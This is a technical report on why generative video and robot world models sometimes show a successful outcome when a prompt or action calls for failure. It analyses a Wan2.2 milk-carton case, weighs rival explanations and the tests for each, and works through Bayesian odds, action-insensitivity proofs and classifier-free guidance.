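# Success Priors in Generative World Models: When the Common Outcome Overrides an Instruction to Fail

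## What it means to tell a generative model to show a failure

Generative image and video models are machine-learning systems that produce an image or clip from a user's text description, or from a photograph to continue from. Robotics researchers give the same kind of model a picture of a scene and a list of motor commands, and it generates a video predicting the outcome of the robot's movements. Some requests describe an attempt that goes wrong, such as a hand that reaches for a cup and knocks it over, but models sometimes generate a video in which the attempt succeeds. The usual explanation is a *success prior*, a learned tendency to generate the successful outcome whatever outcome the request specifies. On this account, the tendency comes from training data in which most attempts succeed.

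### Generation as sampling

There is no single correct picture of a dog. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025), a set of MIT course notes, therefore describes the target as a probability distribution over all possible images, with higher probability for images that look more like dogs. A *generative model* is an algorithm that returns random draws from such a distribution, at least approximately. Nobody can write the distribution down, so developers train the model on a finite collection of examples instead. A model that works as designed should produce outcomes about as often as they appear in that collection, so common outcomes should come out often and rare ones seldom.

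*Conditioning* a generative model means giving it an input *y* that should shape its output. This narrows the distribution, because the model must then sample from *p*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of images or videos *x* given *y*. If *y* is "a dog on a snowy hill", nearly all the probability should be on videos that show a dog, a hill and snow. If *y* describes a man who fails to hang up his coat, the probability of videos that end with the coat on the hook should be close to zero, however common such videos were in training.

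Because the output is sampled at random, the same condition gives a different clip each time. One clip in which a failure turns into a success could be a rare error, so it takes many samples to tell whether the model tends to do this.

### From noise to video

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture.

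In training, developers blend a real clip with noise and have a neural network predict the way back. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, write the blend for a flow model as *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε*, where *x*₀ is the clean clip, *ε* is the noise, and *t* runs from 0 (all clip) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the condition, and it learns to output *ε* − *x*₀, the direction that leads from clip to noise. Following that direction backwards leads from noise to a clip. Generation then takes four steps:

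1. The program fills an array with random numbers. In most video models the array is a compressed version of the clip, which saves computation.
2. The network takes in the array, the current noise level and the condition, and outputs a direction of change.
3. The program moves the array a small distance in that direction and goes back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A decoder expands the finished array into video frames.

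The condition can enter the network in several ways, and Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) list the common ones in their survey, *Robotic Video World Models*. Text usually enters through cross-attention, a type of network layer in which each part of the video draws on an encoding of the words. A first frame usually goes in alongside the noisy array, so the network receives the opening scene in every round. Robot actions enter as numbers, such as joint or gripper positions, or as drawings of the intended motion. This report calls a model *text-conditioned* when a written description steers it and *action-conditioned* when numerical robot commands do.

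In all these cases the condition is an input to the network, and the basic procedure doesn't check the finished clip against it. A prompt affects the video only as far as training has made the network's predictions depend on the prompt, though a setting called guidance can exaggerate that dependence during generation. A network could in principle learn to continue an opening frame very well while making little use of the accompanying sentence or motor commands.

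### World models and their uses

In this report, a *world model* is a model that generates what happens next in a scene, given a starting observation and an action or description. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. The article finds no current consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers value such a model chiefly for its internal representation of the present situation and others for its forecasts, but this report deals only with the forecasts.

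*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, defines the forecasting version in terms of probability distributions. Given a first observation and a sequence of actions, the model has a distribution over videos. The real environment has one too, since the same actions from the same start lead to some outcomes more often than others. A faithful model matches the environment's distribution, including for actions that end badly. The benchmark tests general text-to-video systems alongside purpose-built robot models, which makes sense under this definition because a video generator given a first frame and a sentence about what the robot does next is performing the same task as a world model.

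Robotics has three main uses for these models, and all three depend on telling failure from success.

The first is grading robot policies. A *policy* is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Testing one on hardware is slow because a person has to reset the scene, watch each trial and record the result, as Mei and colleagues point out. A world model can simulate the trial as video instead. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the frames that follow, and the policy reacts to those frames. A person or another AI model then scores the clip. If the world model turns fumbled grasps into clean ones, a poor policy gets a good score.

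In planning, a robot predicts the results of several candidate actions and carries out the one that looks best. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, warn that when the model predicts success-like results for actions that fail, the robot can end up choosing those actions. Searching for the highest-scoring action can make this worse, because the search tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites earlier work on the problem under the name "hallucinating value".

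The remaining use is producing training data. Recording robots is expensive, so researchers generate extra demonstrations as video, and they have begun to generate failures too. *FailureGen* (2026) adapts a world model to produce additional clips of failed robot manipulation. It labels each clip by the events visible in it, which may differ from the failure the researchers intended. If the labels followed the intended failure instead, any clip that showed a success would enter the training set labelled as a failure.

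### Why robot data hold mostly successes

Most robot datasets exist to train policies by imitation, and a policy that imitates a fumbled grasp learns to fumble, so collectors have good reason to leave failures out. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that most datasets are strongly skewed towards successful expert demonstrations, and that failed or near-failed attempts are often discarded or only coarsely labelled.

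Failed attempts are sometimes recorded but then left out of robot training data. For the widely used dataset *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people steered robot arms by hand controller through everyday tasks in 564 scenes and marked whether each attempt succeeded. They recorded 76,000 successful episodes and roughly 16,000 unsuccessful ones, so about one attempt in six failed. The team released the failures but did not count them in the dataset's stated size. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a robot-control model, uses a training subset of 74,604 DROID episodes, all marked successful. *AXIS* (2026), which collects demonstrations from people who control robots through a web browser, removes failed demonstrations along with corrupted files during data cleaning.

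Other failures are never recorded, because skilled operators are trying to succeed. Yang and colleagues note that rare failures and safety-critical interactions are especially hard to capture in quantity.

DROID's episodes are labelled with natural-language commands that name the task (something like "put the cup on the shelf") but not how the attempt ended. Thousands of failed episodes labelled this way could still give a text-conditioned model very few sentences about failure to train on.

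Some datasets do contain many failures, mostly because researchers set out to produce them. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 85,969 failures and 38,385 successes across 85 tasks, so 69% of its recordings are failures. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 62,000 simulated recordings by shifting the position, angle or closing time of reference grasps and logging the pushes, slips and failed pickups that followed. These collections are recent, so earlier models were not trained on them.

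All of these counts concern robots. General video generators learn largely from web video, where no operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that successes outnumber failures there too.

### Stated failure, implied failure and an open outcome

Whether a successful video is a mistake depends on the condition. Take a man hanging up his coat.

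| Kind of condition | Example | What the video should show |
|---|---|---|
| Stated failure | "A man tries to hang his coat on a hook but fails." | The coat does not end up on the hook |
| Implied failure | "A man lifts his coat towards a hook and lets go before it reaches the hook." | The coat falls |
| Unspecified outcome | "A man tries to hang his coat on a hook." | Either result |

A prompt with a *stated failure* gives the outcome but not how it happens. If a man fails to hang up a coat, the coat may slide off or he may miss. The model has to connect the word "fails" with some visible event, which is largely a matter of language. A prompt with an *implied failure* describes only the cause, without any word that means failure, so the model has to predict the physics correctly to show the coat ending up on the floor.

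This report calls it an *override* when the model shows success under either of these conditions. The same video under the third condition is not an error. A model that had learned the proportions of the full DROID release exactly, given a condition with no information about the outcome, would correctly show success about 83% of the time. When the condition states a failure, the correct rate is zero. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of prompt will therefore count some correct samples as errors.

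Robot commands can only imply failure. A sequence of joint positions doesn't specify the result, so an action-conditioned model can get the failure right only by predicting what the movements do to the object. Text prompts can also imply failure. Yang and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to generate the failure prompts for text-conditioned models, and human annotators checked them. In one prompt, a robot attempts to pick up an apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force". An apple weighs one or two newtons, so the grip cannot hold it, but inferring this from the prompt requires some understanding of forces. Another prompt has the robot let go of the apple before it reaches the crate, which is much closer to stating that the task fails. Text prompts therefore vary in how explicitly they call for failure, and a success under the 0.1-newton prompt is weaker evidence that the model ignored an instruction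 than a success under a prompt that uses the word "failed".

### The hypothesis and its two claims

The *success-prior hypothesis* is that a generative model learns to favor successful outcomes because its training data show attempts succeeding far more often than failing, and that this tendency is strong enough to outweigh a condition that states or implies failure.

Yang and colleagues describe a version of this problem in robot world models, which they call "optimism bias". They suggest that a model may predict the future mostly from the opening scene, which in training nearly always led to success, and depend only weakly on the action. They give the example of a video model that showed a milk carton being lifted even though its instruction said the lift should fail.

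The hypothesis combines two claims that need different evidence. The *override claim* is that models show success when the condition calls for failure, and do so often enough to matter. Counting outputs can settle this. The *frequency claim* is that models do this because successes outnumber failures in their training data. Output counts can't establish that cause, since a model that misinterprets the word "fails", or barely responds to any condition, could produce the same videos. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish optimism from *insensitivity*, where a model's predictions hardly differ between succeeding and failing actions. An insensitive model may predict failure for both. Testing the frequency claim properly requires changing the mix of successes and failures in training while holding the rest fixed.

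The frequency claim also has two versions. In one, the model can depict a failure but is too strongly biased towards the common outcome. In the other, the model has seen so few failures that it never learned what a slipping object looks like. Tu and colleagues lean towards the second when they write that success-dominated data give a model little supervision on the consequences of mistimed or misplaced grips. More failure data might help in both cases, but giving the condition more weight should help only in the first.

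One result fits badly with the simplest form of the frequency claim. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a world model whose developers fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a narrower dataset) using only successful demonstrations from the robot dataset BRIDGE. After this training, Prophet still generated realistic failures, with the arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after contact. The evidence consists of example clips, with no failure rate, and the model may have learned what failures look like before fine-tuning.

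## One recorded case and its competing explanations

Yang and colleagues describe one override in enough detail to test the success-prior hypothesis against it. They began with a recording of a GR1 humanoid robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton off a plate. They gave the recording's first frame and a 46-word description to Wan2.2, an open video model from Alibaba. The description covers the scene and the robot reaching out and grasping the carton, then ends with "It then attempts to lift the carton but failed." In the generated video, the robot grasps the carton and lifts it cleanly.

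Two automatic judges scored the clip, both using InternVL3-78B, a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The task-completion judge gave the clip a 0, meaning "not completed". The object-preservation judge checked for objects that vanish, deform or suddenly appear, and passed all 16 frames.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lift to a learned success prior. They think the prior also explains why the carton looks flawless, since the "success template" the model learned includes coherent objects.

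### Why a completion score can mislead

The completion judge had to decide whether the robot completed the instruction, with a reminder to check that the object reaches "the correct final state". The judge could score either the robot's goal or the whole description. These two readings give the same score for most instructions, but opposite scores when the description includes a failure.

| What the generated video shows | Score if the judge checks the goal (lifting the carton) | Score if the judge checks the whole description (a failed lift) |
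|---|---|---|
| The carton rises | 1 | 0 |
| The robot pulls at the carton, which stays on the plate | 0 | 1 |
| The arm never reaches the carton | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues take the score of 0 to mean that the judge checked the whole description. If it had checked only the goal, the override would have scored 1 and raised Wan2.2's average. Their interpretation is plausible, but the judge returned only a digit, without reasons, and its scores differed from human labels on 6 of 48 episodes in a validation test.

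Even on the favorable reading, a 0 doesn't identify an override, because a clip in which the arm never reaches the carton gets the same score. Wan2.2 completed 92% of the benchmark's ordinary robot tasks, but that average doesn't show whether any of the other 8% were overrides. The perfect preservation score doesn't identify an override either, because the judge's questions covered only how the objects looked. The different outcome was visible in the frames, since the judge compared each generated frame with the recording's frame from the same moment.

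Completion scores are also hard to interpret when the scene makes an instruction impossible. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on such instructions, for example by asking them to move a white cup that wasn't in the first frame. Two models added the cup and showed an attempt to move it. A high completion score can therefore mean that a model fabricated an object, and *RoboTrustBench* does not rank models on completion in that part of the benchmark. Adding the cup followed the instruction but contradicted the image, whereas lifting the carton contradicted the instruction. A judge could handle both cases by first recording what happened to the object (lifted, dropped, unmoved, absent from the start) and only then comparing the result with the prompt.

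It is also unclear how much of the carton video the scores cover. Yang and colleagues had the Wan models generate 81 frames, which is three to five seconds depending on the frame rate. They say they evaluated only the first 13 frames of longer clips, which is less than a second, but they also say both judges sampled 16 frames. If the carton slipped out of the robot's hand after the last scored frame, the model would have shown the failure too late for the scores to reflect it. Watching the whole clip would show whether this happened.

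### Where the prior could have come from

The success-prior explanation is most plausible for a model trained on robot demonstrations, where successes are known to outnumber failures. But Yang and colleagues state that the Wan models were not trained on robot manipulation data, and that their results reflect what they learned from internet-scale video. Any success prior in Wan2.2 would therefore have to come from general footage, mostly of people handling things.

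Li and colleagues found some evidence that such footage does shape Wan2.2's robot videos. In preliminary runs, Wan2.2 often showed a human hand doing the task even though the first frame contained a robot arm. Common content replaced what the first frame specified, which makes a prior from general video more plausible. But adding "use the robotic arm" to the prompt made the problem much less common. A few words can therefore override a bias learned from general video, and it is unclear why "but failed" did not. Perhaps the bias towards success is stronger than the bias towards human hands. It may also matter that "robotic arm" names something visible, while "failed" does not.

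*Wan* (Alibaba's Wan Team, 2025) describes the data collected for the earlier Wan2.1 as billions of images and videos from internal copyrighted sources and public ones. Wan2.2 trained on 83% more videos than Wan2.1, according to the model card *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B* (2025). Web video includes whole genres of mishaps, so the balance of successes and failures isn't obvious. The Wan Team excluded amateur recordings with pronounced camera shake. That filter could have removed many home videos of things going wrong, but this is speculation.

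### Rival explanations and how to test them

The simplest alternative is that the model usually shows the failed lift and this clip is a rare error. Yang and colleagues generated one video per condition from a fixed random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so a rerun only produces the same clip. One lift in one attempt is compatible with almost any underlying rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The paper also includes the carton clip because of its outcome. If a model overrode only 5% of failure prompts, someone who looked through 50 of its clips would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one override to publish.

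Repeated sampling would test this. A researcher could run the prompt with 100 different seeds, then use the same seeds for a matched prompt that ends with the robot lifting the carton successfully. Yang and colleagues report neither step for this case. If the robot lifted the carton in only 5 of the 100 clips from the failure prompt, the published clip was an unlucky sample. If it did so in 60, compared with 95 for the success prompt, the failure clause makes a lift less likely but often doesn't prevent it. Xu and colleagues make a similar comparison for robot commands, pairing a succeeding and a failing action sequence from the same starting scene.

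If both prompts produced 95 lifts, the stated outcome would have no effect on the model's output. The researcher could then check whether other instructions have an effect, by changing which hand the robot uses or which object it picks up. A model that switches hands as instructed but lifts the carton regardless of the stated outcome has a problem specific to outcomes. The benchmark's results are for the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, which according to its model card generates a five-second clip in under nine minutes on one consumer graphics card. Two hundred clips would take at most 30 hours.

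Another possibility is that Wan's text encoder, a language model called umT5, may have lost the failure clause. The encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the video network uses to generate video. Of the prompt's 46 words, only "attempts" and "but failed" signal a failure. If the numbers are nearly the same for "but failed" and "and succeeded", the video network cannot respond to the difference. A researcher could test this by encoding several hundred pairs of sentences that differ only in the outcome and training a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart. Accuracy no better than chance on new sentences would suggest that the encoder loses the distinction. High accuracy would show that the encoder preserves it, though the video network might still not have learned to use it.

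The researcher could also test this idea by replacing "but failed" with a visible event, such as the hand sliding off while the carton stays on the plate. If Wan2.2 then shows the failure, the problem was translating the word "failed" into an image. A strong success prior should make the hand lift the carton under either wording.

The prompt may have changed before it was encoded. Wan2.2 has an optional prompt extension step that rewrites the prompt in more detail before generation, and the rewrite could drop or soften the failure. Yang and colleagues don't report whether they used it. Saving the exact text that the encoder receives would show whether the failure was still described there.

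The verbs "grasp" and "lift" in the prompt could also be responsible. A model that mostly matches verbs to movements would show grasping and lifting whatever the rest of the sentence means. Here that looks the same as a success prior, because the verbs name the successful outcome. A prompt whose verb names the failure, such as "The robot tries not to drop the carton but fails," would distinguish the two explanations. A model that matches verbs would show the carton being dropped, which is correct, while a model with a success prior would show the robot holding it firmly.

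The first frame may have had a similar influence, since a carton standing upright in front of a robot looks like the start of a successful pick-up. The 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 can generate from text alone, so a researcher could remove the image and see whether the failure appears. This explanation overlaps with the one Yang and colleagues favor, because they think the opening scene triggers the success prior. To help distinguish the two, a researcher could use a first frame in which the carton is already tipping off the edge of the table and a prompt that mentions only the robot reaching for it. A model that continues the scene should usually show the carton falling, while one with a strong success prior should usually show a catch.

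Another possible explanation is that Wan2.2 is unable to depict a failed lift. The hand has to close on the carton, pull and come away empty while the carton barely moves, and the training videos may contain few examples of that. In the benchmark's separate tests with failure prompts, the judge rated Wan2.2 as preserving the failure 56.4% of the time, which is evidence against a general inability to show failure. But those tests cover several kinds of failure, and a model that can show an apple falling may still be unable to show a carton that won't move. One convincing failed lift among the 100 repeated samples would rule this explanation out.

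If no such clip turned up, a researcher could specify the last frame of a new one. Hugging Face's documentation page *Wan* describes a version of Wan2.1 that generates the video between a given first and last frame. The last frame could show the carton on its plate and the robot's hand empty. If the generated video showed a believable failed attempt, it would show that a closely related model can depict one. If the robot instead lifted the carton and put it back, the result would be ambiguous, because either an inability to depict failure or a success prior could produce it.

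Finally, the model may be biased toward movement rather than success. The Wan Team selected training videos that were "natural, complete, and with significant motion" and sampled mostly static videos less often. A carton that stays on its plate is nearly static, so a bias toward motion would also make the lift more likely.

The settings used to generate the video could strengthen that preference. Wan users usually supply a *negative prompt*, a list of unwanted features, and guidance pushes each generation step away from it. The negative prompt in Hugging Face's example code includes "static" and "still picture". *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B iOS*, the page for an iPhone version of the model, recommends a Chinese default list with the same two items. Yang and colleagues used a guidance scale of 5.0, the same as in Hugging Face's example, but don't specify their negative prompt.

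A researcher could remove those words and rerun the carton prompt. They could also ask for failures with a lot of movement, such as the carton slipping from the robot's hand and bursting on the floor. A model merely biased toward motion should generate these failures readily, whereas one with a success prior should again show the robot succeeding.

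## Why a common outcome could outweigh an instruction: the theory

Under the success-prior hypothesis, a model's prediction depends on how common success is and how strongly a condition points to failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Under this rule, a large majority of successes can override a clear instruction to fail only if the model has also learned the instruction's meaning weakly.

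### The odds of failure under a condition

As an invented example, suppose a video model trains on a million captioned clips of people attempting things, with 950,000 successes and 50,000 failures. The word "fails" appears in 10% of the captions for failures and 0.1% of the captions for successes, since a caption like "he fails twice, then hangs up the coat" describes a success. The word therefore accompanies 5,000 failures and 950 successes. Given a caption containing "fails", a model that has learned this dataset exactly shows a failure 5,000 times out of 5,950, or 84% of the time.

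The general formula takes two steps. For a condition *y*, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(failure | *y*) = *p*(*y* | failure) × *p*(failure) / *p*(*y*),

and the same equation holds with "success" in place of "failure". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *p*(*y*) and leaves the odds form:

*p*(failure | *y*) / *p*(success | *y*) = [*p*(*y* | failure) / *p*(*y* | success)] × [*p*(failure) / *p*(success)].

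The last bracket is the odds of failure without any condition, here 1 to 19. The bracket before it is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more often the condition accompanies a failure than a success. For "fails" the ratio is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. Multiplying the two gives odds of failure of 100/19, about 5.3 to 1, which is the same 84% probability.

A vaguer phrase has much less effect. If "tries to" appears in 15% of failure captions and 10% of success captions, its likelihood ratio is 1.5. It raises the odds of failure from 1/19 to 1.5/19, so the model should show failures about 7% of the time, only slightly more than the 5% it would show with no caption. At this base rate, a condition needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to make failure as likely as success.

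The strength of the word "fails" in a prompt depends on what share of the clips captioned "fails" actually show a failure. Adding successful clips without that word in their captions wouldn't change this share. Another million of them would roughly double the odds of success to 39 to 1, but "fails" would then appear in about half as large a share of the success captions. Its likelihood ratio would therefore double too, and the model should still show a failure 84% of the time.

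A high base rate alone therefore can't explain why a model overrides a clear instruction. If a model trained on this dataset showed success for 93% of prompts containing "fails", its outputs would imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for that word, although the training captions supported a ratio of 100.

The base rate could still matter indirectly, by making the word "fails" harder to learn. Training reduces the average error over all clips, and only 0.6% of the captions in this example contain the word, so a network could handle them badly without raising the average much. Training on ten times as many clips with the same 95% success rate could test this. The odds would stay at 19 to 1, but the training set would contain ten times as many failures. If overrides became rarer, the shortage of examples was part of the problem.

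When captions name only the task, as in DROID, the same words accompany successes and failures, so a model can't learn from them which outcome to expect. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the caption doesn't change the odds of success.

### A prior from the scene and a residual from the action

Yang and colleagues express the hypothesis for robot world models as a product of two factors. With *o* for the opening observation, *a* for the action and *x* for the video, they propose that

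*p*(*x* | *o*, *a*) ∝ prior(*x* | *o*) × residual(*x* | *o*, *a*),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one". The prior covers the futures that the opening scene suggests, most of them successful. The residual covers whatever difference the action makes.

Any model fits this equation, including a perfect one, because the residual can be defined as the model's distribution divided by any prior that rules nothing out. Suppose the prior gives success a probability of 0.95, and the robot performs an action that always fails. A residual of 0 for successful videos and 20 for failed ones gives success a probability of 0.95 × 0 = 0 and failure a probability of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is correct. If a model does not use the action at all, the residual is 1 for every video.

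The equation becomes a hypothesis only if we also assume, as Yang and colleagues do, that the residual is weak. In terms of odds, the residual must favor failure by less than the prior favors success.

The theory predicts that models should differ in physical consistency and that good-looking videos can still show success for actions that should fail. Neither prediction tests the theory very sharply, since a model that misread its motor commands would also produce good-looking videos of the wrong outcome. A stricter test would use a scene in which most training attempts had failed and give the model an action that succeeds. If the scene outweighs the action, the model should show a failure.

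The prior in this equation also varies from scene to scene. The odds might be 100 to 1 in favor of success when a carton stands upright beside an open hand, and 1 to 1 when it is already tipping off the table. An instruction that works in one scene could therefore fail in another, even if the model interprets it the same way in both.

### How a model can ignore the action at no cost

Xu and colleagues offer a reason the residual might be weak. They prove that if the training data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit those data as well as any other.

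Each record in their setting consists of a situation *o*, an action *a* and an outcome, success or failure. A predictor *f*(*o*, *a*) outputs a score for success, and training compares that score with the recorded outcome. The assumption of one action per situation means that some rule π gives the recorded action from the situation alone, so *a* = π(*o*) in every record. The proof then runs as follows:

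1. Take any predictor *f*, however sensitive it is to the action.
2. Define a new predictor *h*(*o*) = *f*(*o*, π(*o*)), which needs only the situation as input.
3. In every record *a* = π(*o*), so *h*(*o*) and *f*(*o*, *a*) are the same number.
4. Identical predictions have identical errors, so the two predictors have the same average error on the training data.

Suppose every recording with a cup on the left of the table shows the gripper closing around the cup and the cup rising. A predictor could learn either that a closed gripper lifts things or that cups on the left rise. Both rules fit the recordings perfectly. They lead to different predictions only for actions missing from the data, such as opening the gripper too early.

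Real datasets easily meet the assumption. Camera images almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so nearly every situation in a robot dataset occurs once, with one action. This holds whether the dataset is mostly failures or mostly successes, so the result doesn't depend on success being common. The base rate only determines the direction of error in a model that is insensitive to actions. Such a model will tend to predict success for failing actions if it was trained mostly on successes, and the reverse if it was trained mostly on failures.

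Xu and colleagues claim only that their proposition "allows an action-insensitive fit", not that trained networks adopt one. A network uses the same parameters for every situation, and a general rule about grippers may be easier to learn than a separate fact about each scene. The world model Prophet still generated failures after fine-tuning on successes alone, which suggests that some networks carry over what they have learned about failure. The proof uses a simplified predictor with two outcomes, but the argument extends to video models because step 4 works for any measure of error. It still doesn't determine which of the equally good solutions training will find.

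Their next proposition shows when a predictor does better by using the action. Suppose the data include two actions from exactly the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, and the best it can do is 50%. Under the logarithmic error that Xu and colleagues use, its error is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that gives each correct outcome a probability of 90% has an error of only 0.21 per pair. The benefit of using the action depends on how common such pairs are. If they make up 1% of the records, ignoring the action on them adds at most about 0.007 to the best achievable average error. Xu and colleagues later built training data around this idea.

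### Classifier-free guidance

Guidance can give even a weakly learned condition a large effect. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers remove the condition from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During generation, the program runs the network both ways in each round and combines the two directions of change:

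guided direction = *d*(∅) + *w* × [*d*(*y*) − *d*(∅)].

Here *d*(*y*) is the direction with the condition, *d*(∅) is the direction without it, and *w* is the *guidance scale*. At *w* = 1 the formula reduces to *d*(*y*), the ordinary conditional model. Larger values of *w* exaggerate the difference the condition makes.

Guidance can greatly improve image quality. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of the image generator DiT-XL/2. A guidance scale of just 1.5 reduced its FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 9.62 to 2.27.

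In an idealised case, the effect on the odds is easy to work out. The directions correspond to slopes of the log-probability, meaning the changes that would make a noisy clip more probable. Adding *w* times a difference of logarithms is the same as multiplying by a ratio raised to the power *w*, so the sampler should draw from a distribution proportional to

*p*(*x*) × [*p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*)]^*w*.

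*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that starts from the conditional distribution and raises the ratio in brackets to the power *w* − 1. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the condition given the clip. If this probability depends only on whether the clip shows success or failure, guidance raises the likelihood ratio to the power *w* but does not change the original odds.

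With 19-to-1 odds for success, the share of failures would be:

| Learned likelihood ratio for failure | Scale 1 | Scale 5 | Scale 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A ratio of 1.5 grows to about 17 at guidance scale 7, which raises failures from 7% to 47%. Guidance can't help if the instruction makes no difference to the model, because the ratio is then 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. If the wording slightly favors success, perhaps because "lift" is more strongly associated with success than "failed" is with failure, guidance makes failures even rarer.

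At these odds and the milk-carton clip's scale of 5, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would be enough to produce failures half the time. If the carton prompt usually produces a successful lift, the model barely distinguishes failed lifts from successful ones, the odds for that scene are much higher than 19 to 1, or the ideal formula doesn't describe what the sampler does.

The effect of guidance also depends on which two network runs it compares. If the program uses a negative prompt in place of the missing condition, guidance amplifies the difference between the two prompts. If both runs include the first frame, guidance amplifies the effect of the text but not of the frame.

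### Why real guidance departs from the ideal

The table assumes that the network's two predictions belong to a single consistent probability model, but training doesn't guarantee this. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) points out that the ratio of the two distributions gives a genuine probability for the condition only if they are consistent under Bayes' rule.

A deeper problem is that the formula applies the power at every noise level, but amplifying two noisy distributions doesn't give the same result as amplifying the clean ones and then adding noise. Suppose 5% of outcomes are failures without the condition and 7.3% are failures with it, and noise replaces half of the outcomes with coin flips. Amplifying the clean distributions at scale 7 and then adding the noise gives 49% failures. Adding the noise first gives only 36%, because the noise reduces much of the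 condition's effect before it is amplified.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace this observation to work from 2023 and describe a later proof that two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produce different distributions under guidance and that neither is the ideal one. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a similar departure in models that generate by filling in masked symbols instead of using continuous noise, at every guidance strength above zero.

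In some cases guidance could even make failures rarer. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) analyse a condition that allows several kinds of output, some more common than others. Early in generation, when the array is mostly noise, guidance pulls every sample towards a weighted average of those kinds, which lies closest to the common ones. Later, each sample settles into one kind. The rare kinds are still possible at that stage, but few samples are near enough to reach them. In their experiments on current image generators, strong guidance in the early rounds reduced the overall variety of the images, as this account predicts.

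Suppose a model has learned "fails" so weakly that 93% of its unguided clips for that prompt still show success. Early guidance might then eliminate the remaining failures, because success is the common kind of output under the prompt, whereas the ideal formula predicts the opposite. Jin and colleagues' analysis may not apply here, though, because it models the distribution without a condition as a single bell-shaped cloud. That cloud has no separate successes and failures, so it has no majority of successes for guidance to push away from.

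Pfrommer and colleagues also use a single cloud, and find that guidance exaggerates the features of each kind of output and concentrates samples around the image the model would generate from zero noise. They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image generator, with prompts that left a detail open, such as whether the subject faces left or right, and whose unguided results split almost evenly between the two versions. As they raised the guidance scale, a growing share of 512 samples matched the version in the zero-noise image, though some of the other version remained. Guidance could similarly increase the share of successes under a prompt that leaves the outcome open, if the zero-noise clip showed a success.

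So the 47% in the table is calculated for an ideal sampler and does not predict how any real generator will behave. Running one failure prompt at several guidance scales with the same random seeds would show which effect is stronger in a given model.

### Policies asked for a poor result

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied a related problem in policies that take the desired result as an input. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a network on recorded episodes from video games and simulated robots. Each recorded step is labeled with a *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come in that episode, and the network learns to predict the next action from this number and the recent history. At test time, the user supplies the number, choosing a high one to request expert play or a low one to request poor play. In a task with only two outcomes, where 1 means success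 and 0 means failure, entering 0 is much like telling a video model to show a failure.

At first these requests seemed to work. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted, and matched almost perfectly on some, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah. For the robot tasks in that test, the training data came from an agent's whole learning history, so they contained both clumsy and competent behavior.

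Later tests were less encouraging. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged robot, requesting several levels of performance. It scored well above the request at every level. A possible reason, based on the network's internal weights, is that its first attention layer drew mostly on the robot's state and very little on the requested return when choosing an action. A redesigned network that processes the request separately cut the average error on this robot from 23.2 to 3.5, with requests ranging from 0 to 100. Both networks were trained on the same data, so the mix of good and bad episodes can't have been the whole cause.

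Decision Transformer's error also depended on its training data. On HalfCheetah, its average error was 7.2 when it learned from an agent's whole learning history and 36.9 when it learned from a single policy of medium skill. The pattern was the same but weaker for the other three robots. Part of the gap may come from the scale, which Tanaka and colleagues fitted to the range of returns in each dataset, so a given error counts for more where the range is narrow. Likelihood ratios are another plausible explanation. If one policy produced every episode, much of the variation in return probably came from chance, so a requested return is only weak evidence of which action to take. Even a perfect learner would then respond weakly to it. With single-policy data, the redesigned network barely lowered the HalfCheetah error, to 36.3, although it did lower the error for the other robots.

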